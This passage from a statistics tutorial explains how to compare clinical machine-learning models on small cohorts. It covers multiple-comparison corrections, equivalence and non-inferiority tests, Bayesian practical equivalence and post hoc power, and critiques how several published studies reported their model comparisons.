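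Benjamini–Hochberg starts from the same threshold of 0.0033 and relaxes it only if several p-values are small. That rarely happens in a cohort where each real difference has little chance of producing a small p-value. The procedure's four rejections in the worked example required four p-values of 0.012 or less, which would be unusual if the models differed by only a few points.

Correction reduces power especially sharply for a t-test on five fold differences, because extreme values are common in a t-distribution with only four degrees of freedom. With one five-fold run and the expected spread between folds, the corrected resampled t-test requires a lead of about 21 points at the 0.05 level and 47 points at the Bonferroni threshold. Its power to detect a five-point difference drops from 9% to less than 1%. With ten runs, the required lead rises only from about 12 to 18 points. Repeating cross-validation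 several times is therefore well worth the computing time when a study compares many models.

### Fewer planned comparisons

The most effective way to reduce the power lost to correction is to test fewer pairs. Many clinical studies do not need all 15. If the aim is to find out whether any model improves on logistic regression, five comparisons against it are enough, and the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.0033 to 0.01. In the worked example, the pair with p = 0.004 would be significant if it were one of these five.

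*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends this design for testing a new method against existing ones. The team has to choose the reference model before seeing any results. If it chooses the model with the best score, it has in effect looked at all 15 pairs, and the threshold for five comparisons is too lenient. Comparisons with a single reference also fit the theory better, because Benjamini and Yekutieli say their proof covers comparisons of many treatments with one control, at least for one-sided tests.

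A team can go further and name one primary comparison, which needs no correction, and describe the other 14 as exploratory. It can also name one primary measure and one primary outcome. Accuracy and AUC usually rise and fall together, so a second measure adds tests without adding much information.

A study that must compare all pairs can use a less strict threshold than Bonferroni's. Tukey's method uses the distribution of the gap between the highest and lowest scores among several equally good models. For six models with normally distributed and equally correlated scores, it declares a pair significantly different if p is below about 0.0044, compared with 0.0033 for Bonferroni. In the worked example, it would find two significant differences instead of one. The gain is small and depends on assumptions that are difficult to check in a cohort of 80.

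### An overall test first

Demšar also recommends starting with a Friedman test of whether any of the models differ. For $k$ models ranked on each of $N$ datasets, the test statistic is

$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

where $R_j$ is the average rank of model $j$. If the result is significant, the Nemenyi test can then compare all pairs. It declares two models different if their average ranks differ by at least

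$$\mathrm{CD}=q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q_\alpha$ is a critical value that allows for the number of models. For six models and a level of 0.05, it is 2.85.

In Demšar's example, the choice of comparisons affected how many significant differences he found in the same data. He compared four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. The versions differed in which settings he tuned. The Friedman test was significant, but the Nemenyi test for all six pairs found no significant differences at the 0.05 level. When he compared only the untuned version with each of the other three, the Bonferroni correction gave one significant difference and Holm's procedure gave two.

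These tests are meant for results from separate datasets. Demšar knew of no version of the Friedman test that accounted for the dependence between folds of one dataset. Researchers who apply the standard Friedman test to five folds of one dataset will get false positives more often than they expect.

The Nemenyi test would not solve the problem of few folds. In the lung-imaging study of HSV-Net, the seven methods finished in the same order in all five folds. The test would require a gap of 4.03 ranks for significance, so only three of the 21 pairs would be significant, all between methods near opposite ends of the ranking. HSV-Net and the runner-up are one rank apart, so the test would need 82 folds to separate them, even if the order never changed.

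Pairwise tests still need correction after a significant overall test. If one of the six models fails badly and the other five are equally good, the Friedman test will probably detect the failure. If the researchers then run uncorrected pairwise tests at the 0.05 level, they have about a 29% chance of finding at least one false difference among the five good models, even if each test is valid.

### When A and C differ but B differs from neither

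Pairwise tests can give results that seem contradictory. Suppose a study compares three models on the 80 participants. Model A is right about 66 of them, Model B about 60 and Model C about 54, and each pair of models has 16 discordant participants. The exact test gives p = 0.004 for A against C and p = 0.21 for each of the other two pairs. After Holm's correction for three tests, only the difference between A and C is significant.

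When a test separates A from C but cannot separate B from either, the data are not sufficient to show whether B belongs with A or with C. Demšar recommends reporting this, and his example is a version of C4.5 that the data could not place in either group. He calls a conclusion similar to "B is as good as both A and C" statistical nonsense, because a model cannot belong to two groups that differ from each other. His diagrams for such results draw a line between models that the test could not separate, and readers can easily mistake the line for a sign that those models are equal.

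If A and C really differ in the three-model study, B cannot be exactly as good as both, so at least one of the two non-rejections must be a missed difference. The four procedures control false rejections but don't limit how often real differences are missed. A procedure that never rejected anything would have an FDR of zero. If one of the six models were truly five points better than the other five, there would be five real differences, and Bonferroni-corrected tests on 80 people would detect an average of 0.13 of the five.

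## How to report a difference that was not detected

Most comparisons of models on 80 participants find no statistically significant difference, whether or not the models differ. Such a result provides little evidence either way, but many researchers write as if they had found that the models perform equally well.

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned against treating a non-significant result in a clinical trial as evidence that there is no difference. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it had only 100, which left a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference that the researchers considered worthwhile really existed. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval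 included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Concluding that a treatment doesn't work because a trial found no significant effect can delay the adoption of a useful treatment. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack, only five of which found a significant effect. A combined analysis showed that the drugs reduced mortality by 22%, but doctors were slow to recognise this because most of the individual results were not significant.

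Programmers can build the mistake into code. *How to Compare Models Statistically*, an online tutorial, compares two types of model on 1,000 artificial cases, using three runs of five-fold cross-validation and the naive paired t-test. If the p-value is 0.05 or more, its code prints "models are statistically equivalent". A table later in the tutorial has the correct wording, "No evidence the models differ".

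Suppose a team used this rule on the cohort of 80 with a valid test. If one model were truly five points better, the code would still print "equivalent" in about 83% of studies. With 40 participants, it would do so in 89%, so a team that collected less data would be more likely to wrongly report that its models are equivalent.

### What a three-point gap leaves open

Suppose Model A scores about three points higher than Model B in the cohort of 80. If 20% of participants are discordant and the trained models are treated as fixed, the standard error is 5.0 points, the p-value is 0.55 and the 95% interval is about −7 to +13 points. If the claim is about the learning procedures instead, dependence between folds widens the interval to about −9 to +15 points, even after ten runs of five-fold cross-validation.

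Among 1,000 new patients, Model A might therefore make anywhere from 130 fewer errors than Model B to 70 more. True differences of zero and six points fit the data about equally well, because both are three points from the observed gap. A paper that reports "no difference" gives only one value from this range.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. It assumes that the models differ by at least the equivalence margin $\Delta$, and the data have to contradict this. Because the difference could be too large in either direction, the researchers run two one-sided tests:

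$$z_1=\frac{\hat\delta+\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad z_2=\frac{\hat\delta-\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

If $z_1$ is above 1.645, they can reject the hypothesis that Model A is worse by the margin or more. If $z_2$ is below −1.645, they can reject the hypothesis that Model A is better by the margin or more. They conclude that the models are equivalent only if they reject both hypotheses. Each test has a false-positive rate of 5%, and the pair needs no correction for multiple testing because the true difference cannot be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

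The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end.

With a margin of five points and an observed gap of three, the two one-sided p-values are 0.054 and 0.34. The larger one is the p-value for the equivalence test, so this study is far from showing equivalence. It also does not show a difference, since the ordinary p-value is 0.55.

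No other result from these 80 people could have shown equivalence either. Even if the two models had exactly the same accuracy, the 90% interval would be about ±8 points, which is wider than the margin. An observed gap of zero could be enough with about 217 participants, but almost any other gap would be too large. For 80% power when the models are truly equal, the study needs

$$n=\frac{\psi\,(1.645+1.28)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

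participants, or about 685. The value 1.28 appears instead of the usual 0.84 because the interval can cross the margin at either end, and the two risks together must stay at 20%. If one model is truly two points better, which is still well inside the margin, the study needs about 1,370 participants. A cohort of 80 has 80% power to show equivalence only with a margin of about 15 points, and few doctors would call a 15-point difference unimportant.

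### Non-inferiority

Often only one direction matters. If Model B is a logistic regression on routine blood values and Model A is a neural network that needs an MRI scan, a hospital may only need to know that Model B is not much worse. A non-inferiority test therefore uses just one of the two one-sided tests. In clinical trials, researchers usually run it at a level of 0.025, which is equivalent to checking that the unfavourable end of the ordinary 95% interval stays within the margin.

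The table shows how much these tests depend on the discordant share when the margin is five points and the fixed models are truly equal.

| Discordant share | 90% interval with 80 participants and no observed gap | Participants for equivalence, 80% power | Participants for non-inferiority, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±4.1 points | 172 | 157 |
| 10% | ±5.8 points | 343 | 314 |
| 20% | ±8.2 points | 685 | 628 |
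| 35% | ±10.9 points | 1,199 | 1,099 |

The interval for 80 participants fits within the margin only in the first row. That row has only four discordant participants, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

In the three-point example, Model B could be up to 13 points less accurate than Model A. A hospital therefore can't conclude from the study that it is safe to replace the neural network with the logistic regression.

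### How to justify the margin

The result depends on the margin, so a paper has to explain how the margin was chosen. It is best to start from the number of patients affected. A margin of five percentage points in accuracy means accepting up to 50 extra errors per 1,000 patients. Doctors and patients can then judge whether the simpler model's advantages, such as avoiding a scan, are worth that many errors.

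They also need to know which kind of error would increase. Missing a cancer usually does more harm than sending a healthy person for another test, and two models with the same accuracy can differ in how often they do each. A study may therefore need separate margins for sensitivity (the share of ill people whom a model identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears). Each estimate then uses only part of an already small cohort, which makes it less precise. Only 40 of the 80 participants are ill, so with 20% of them discordant, the 90% interval for a difference in sensitivity is at least ±11.6 points.

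The margin must also be smaller than the better model's advantage over a simple baseline. If the neural network is only four points more accurate than guessing from age and sex, a margin of five points would let a model that is no better than that guess pass as non-inferior.

Researchers should fix the margin before they see any results. A team that sees a 90% interval of −5 to +11 points and then chooses a margin of 12 learns nothing about the models from the interval falling inside that margin. Nor should a team choose 15 points just because that is the smallest margin 80 participants can test.

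### Bayesian practical equivalence

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the difference is small. It begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible difference was before the study, and combines it with the data to produce a posterior distribution. Corani and Benavoli (2015) developed a version for cross-validation, the Bayesian correlated t-test, which accounts for the overlap between training sets. They also showed how to combine its results across several datasets.

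The researchers choose a region of practical equivalence, which serves as the equivalence margin. *Bayesian comparison of learning algorithms for dummies*, part of the documentation for baycomp, a software package for these tests, gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 85.14% and 85.13%, a difference that is negligible in practice. The test calculates the posterior probabilities that Model B is better by more than the margin, that the models are practically equivalent, and that Model A is better by more than the margin. If one of these probabilities exceeds a threshold such as 95%, the researchers report that conclusion. Otherwise the result is undecided.

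With the usual flat prior, the posterior distribution of the true difference $\delta$ is

$$\delta\sim t_{J-1}\!\left(\bar D,\ \left(\frac1J+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)S^2\right), \qquad \rho=\frac1K$$

where the first value in brackets is the centre and the second is the squared scale. The calculation is the same as in the corrected resampled t-test. For the fold differences of Models A and B, with their mean of 5.0 points, the corrected p-value was 0.41, and the posterior probability that Model A is better at all is 1 − 0.41/2, or 79%. The table shows what happens with different regions.

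| Region of practical equivalence | Model B better | Practically equivalent | Model A better | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 17% | 9% | 75% | Undecided |
| ±3 points | 11% | 26% | 63% | Undecided |
| ±5 points | 7% | 43% | 50% | Undecided |
| ±10 points | 3% | 77% | 21% | Undecided |

On the same data, the probability of practical equivalence ranges from 9% to 77% depending on the region chosen, so it means little unless the team reports the region and explains the choice. In this cohort, "undecided" is by far the most likely result. Even if the average difference were zero, the probability of a difference within ±5 points would be only about 46% after one run with the expected spread between folds, and about 63% after unlimited runs.

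The result also depends on the prior. A flat prior treats a difference of 40 points as just as plausible as one of two points, which few researchers believe. Suppose a team assumes that true differences between competing models follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of five points. If a bell curve also describes the data, the probability that Models A and B are within five points of each other rises from 47% to 75%. But under this prior, the probability is already 68% before any data are collected. A paper that uses such a prior should therefore also report the result under a flat prior, so that readers can see how much the data from the 80 participants contributed.

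"Undecided" is still better than "not significant", because readers are unlikely to mistake it for "equal". An ordinary confidence interval with a stated margin gives much the same information and does not require a prior.

### Power calculated from the observed difference

Reviewers sometimes ask a team to explain a non-significant result by calculating the power of its study afterwards. If the team uses the observed difference as the true one, as in the gallbladder cancer study, the answer contains nothing new. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, called the approach fundamentally flawed and documented that it was widespread. The University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* gives the reason: the p-value completely determines the calculated power. For a two-sided test based on a bell curve, the two correspond like this:

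| p-value | Power calculated from the observed difference |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.30 | 18% |
| 0.55 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 6% |

Power calculated from the observed difference is determined by the p-value and is below 50% for every non-significant result, so reporting "p = 0.55, power 9%" gives the same information twice. The calculation can also mislead. Someone who believes that higher power makes a non-significant result better evidence of equality would prefer a study with p = 0.10 to one with p = 0.80, although the data from the first study point more strongly towards a difference.

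*The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (Replication Index, 2016) defends calculating power from observed effects, but agrees that the result is often uninformative for a single test, such as a model comparison with one p-value.

A collection of statistical advice from East Carolina University ranks a sample-size calculation made before the study as best, followed by the width of the confidence interval. It calls power calculated afterwards for a difference that would matter biologically "a poor third choice", and power at the observed difference "pathetic".

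It is also useful to report, alongside the interval, the smallest difference that the design could reliably have detected. A blog summary, *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024), defines this as the smallest true effect for which the lower confidence limit lies above zero with the chosen probability. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, it is about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which is 14 points for two fixed models in the cohort of 80. The team should calculate it from the planned sample size and a discordant share from earlier data.

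The detectable difference is a property of the design, not an upper bound on the true difference. With an observed gap of +3 points, the interval excludes advantages for Model A above 13 points. With an observed gap of −3 points, it would exclude advantages above 7 points, even though the design and its detectable difference are the same.

### A breast-tissue study that could not reach significance

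In *Toward AI-Assisted Precision Diagnostics in Breast Cancer*, Arefin, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to mark cells in stained breast tissue and sort them into four grades of staining. Some grades are rare, so they tried five strategies that give rare grades more weight during training or show them to the network more often. They used five performance measures to compare each strategy with plain training, making 25 comparisons. The 220 images came from 44 source groups, which probably correspond to microscope slides, and the researchers kept each group within one of five outer folds.

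Plain training had the best average on all five measures, and the paper concludes that the more complex strategies "did not improve" overall segmentation. None of the 25 Wilcoxon tests was significant. The lowest p-value was 0.0625, and every p-value was 0.3125 after Holm's procedure. These are the lowest values that five folds and five comparisons per measure allow, so no difference could have been significant.

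The conclusion is still reasonable because better evidence supports it. The five strategies had Dice scores between 0.8 and 1.6 points lower than plain training, and each scored lower in all five folds. Arefin and colleagues also resampled the source groups 20,000 times. The 95% interval for every strategy and measure lay entirely on the side of worse performance. For the best of the five strategies, the interval for the Dice score ran from 1.5 to 0.3 points worse.

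The resampling leaves out variation from training, which the corrected resampled t-test partly includes. That test, applied to the published effect sizes, would give p-values between about 0.02 and 0.05 for the Dice score, and Holm's procedure would raise the lowest to about 0.11.

The researchers did much of this well. They compared every strategy with one reference instead of testing all pairs, reported each difference with an interval, and explained the limit of 0.0625 in the text. The abstract omits that explanation, so people who read only the abstract may think the tests could have detected a difference. It could say more exactly that the strategies scored 0.8 to 1.6 Dice points lower than plain training on this dataset, that resampling gave no sign of an improvement, and that five folds were too few for the planned test to reach significance.

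### A stroke study with 15 test patients

In *Automatic Segmentation of Ischaemic Stroke Lesions Using Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Martínez Cegarra, Zapata Pérez and Martínez-Alajarín (2026) used scans taken on admission to predict which brain tissue a stroke would destroy. They developed their models on 133 patients and tested them on 15 others. The average Dice score was 0.210 for a single convolutional network, 0.224 for a cascade of two such networks and 0.163 for a transformer.

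The single network scored 4.7 points higher than the transformer (95% interval −6.4 to +16.3, p = 0.54). With an interval this wide, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of about 16 points or more, which is as large as the transformer's average score. If the true gap were 4.7 points, a study would need about 180 test patients to detect it with 80% power.

Martínez Cegarra and colleagues used the patient as the unit of analysis, gave an interval with every p-value and wrote plainly that 15 patients were too few to establish that any model was better. They nevertheless concluded that the convolutional networks "retained a practical advantage" over the transformer and that the cascade's benefit does not justify its cost. An accurate statement of the first result would be that the convolutional networks scored higher than the transformer on these 15 patients.

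For the cascade, the interval runs from 10 points worse than the single network to 11 points better, so these data do not show that any benefit is small. A team may still reasonably decline to run two networks without evidence of a benefit. The researchers argue that their set-up favoured the cascade, because its second network was trained with outlines that the first had produced for patients it had been trained on. This could equally have held the cascade back, because outlines for new patients are usually worse and the second network may have learned to rely too heavily on the outlines.

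The paper also contains three statistical slips. It states that every interval included zero, but the interval for the cascade's lead over the transformer in detecting separate lesions runs from +0.1 to +6.7 points. It gives a p-value of 0.583 for the 0.1-point gap between the cascade's two stages, but that value belongs to the comparison of the cascade with the single network. That comparison's Holm-adjusted p-value should be 1.000, not 0.583, because Holm's procedure never gives a larger raw p-value a smaller adjusted one. None of them changes the main result, but each is easy to make when reporting many comparisons.

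### A cytology study and the meaning of "large"

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, classified 4,049 images of cervical cells. They compared the best single network with an ensemble that averages two networks' predictions, using five folds and three random seeds. They applied the corrected resampled t-test and Holm's procedure to eight measures and found no significant difference. They correctly warned that non-significance is not evidence that the ensemble brings no practical gain.

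They then describe most of the improvements as having "medium-to-large practical magnitude". This refers to a standardised effect size, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across the 15 results. For macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the cell types, the effect size was 0.88, which is conventionally considered large. The scores were 0.9824 and 0.9847, a difference of 0.23 percentage points. The ensemble classified about nine more of the 4,049 cells correctly.

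Dividing a difference by its spread between folds shows how consistent the difference is, not how much it matters. The spread was small here because each fold contained about 810 images. Larger folds would reduce it further and increase the effect size without helping any additional patients. For a given number of folds and repeats, the effect size also contains the same information as the p-value. In this study, dividing the effect size by 0.563 gives the $t$ of the corrected test, so an effect size of 0.88 always corresponds to p = 0.14.

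The 95% interval for the difference in macro-F1, calculated from these numbers, is about −0.1 to +0.5 points. If the researchers had set an equivalence margin of one point beforehand, they could have reported that the two models were practically equivalent on this measure. That conclusion would apply only to images like these, because cells from the same original image could appear in both the training and test sets.

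A clearer report would give each difference, including those reported as percentages, in the units of the measure and explain what it means for patients. For example, the paper reports that the ensemble reduced one error measure by 43%, but this was a fall from 0.0028 to 0.0016, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.29.

### Choosing the simpler model

When a test detects no difference between two models, many teams choose the simpler one because it costs less or is easier for doctors to check. These are sound practical reasons of the kind Rathod and colleagues recommended, and the test result adds almost no further support for the choice.

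Albzour and Lam treated similar evidence differently when they chose the size of their ensemble. They preferred two networks to one although no improvement was significant, then decided against a third and fourth partly because no further improvement was significant. They also had other reasons, because the second network brought larger gains than the later ones and its selection did not depend on how they weighted the measures. Those reasons, together with the extra computation that more networks require, justify the decision better than the p-values do.

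A team can also agree in advance to keep a simple model unless a complex one is shown to be more accurate. This rule makes sense when the complex model is expensive or hard to check. The paper should still report how much less accurate the simple model might be. If Model B is the logistic regression and the interval runs from −9 to +15 points, a hospital that chooses Model B saves the cost of the scans but may misclassify up to 150 more patients in every 1,000. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the disease and on what happens after a wrong result.

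### What to report

Oh (2026) argues in *Position* that claims should match the strength of their evidence, which takes honest wording rather than new experiments. In an analysis of ten public benchmarks, more than half of the comparisons between top models lacked at least one property that readers would expect of a better model, such as winning on most tasks. One of Oh's criteria for a meaningful improvement is the same kind of standardised effect size that Albzour and Lam used, so it also measures consistency more than practical importance.

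The table lists what readers need in order to judge a comparison, with an example from the invented cohort.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Cohort | 80 participants, 40 with the disease |
| Unit of analysis | The participant; all data from one person stay in one fold |
| Folds and repeats | Ten runs of five outer folds, with tuning in four inner folds |
| Test | Two-sided corrected resampled t-test on all 50 fold differences |
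| Family | Five comparisons with logistic regression, on accuracy |
| Correction | Holm, at a level of 0.05 |
| Difference and 95% interval | +3 points, −9 to +15 |
| p-values | 0.61 raw, 1.00 adjusted |
| Equivalence margin | 5 points, or 50 errors per 1,000 patients, agreed with doctors beforehand |
| Detectable difference | About 16 points with 80% power, before correction |

Phrases such as "performed comparably" and "no difference between the models" are best kept for studies that have tested equivalence. These three sentences fit the most common situations:

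- When the study could not settle the question: "Model A was 3 points more accurate than logistic regression (95% interval −9 to +15; p = 0.61, or 1.00 after Holm's correction for five comparisons), so we cannot tell whether either model is better by more than our 5-point margin."
- When a larger study has shown equivalence: "In 900 participants, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy was −2 to +3 points, which lies within the 5-point margin that we set in advance, so we consider the models equivalent in accuracy."
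- When the team chooses the simpler model anyway: "We chose logistic regression because it needs no MRI scan, and we accept that it may be up to 15 points less accurate than Model A."
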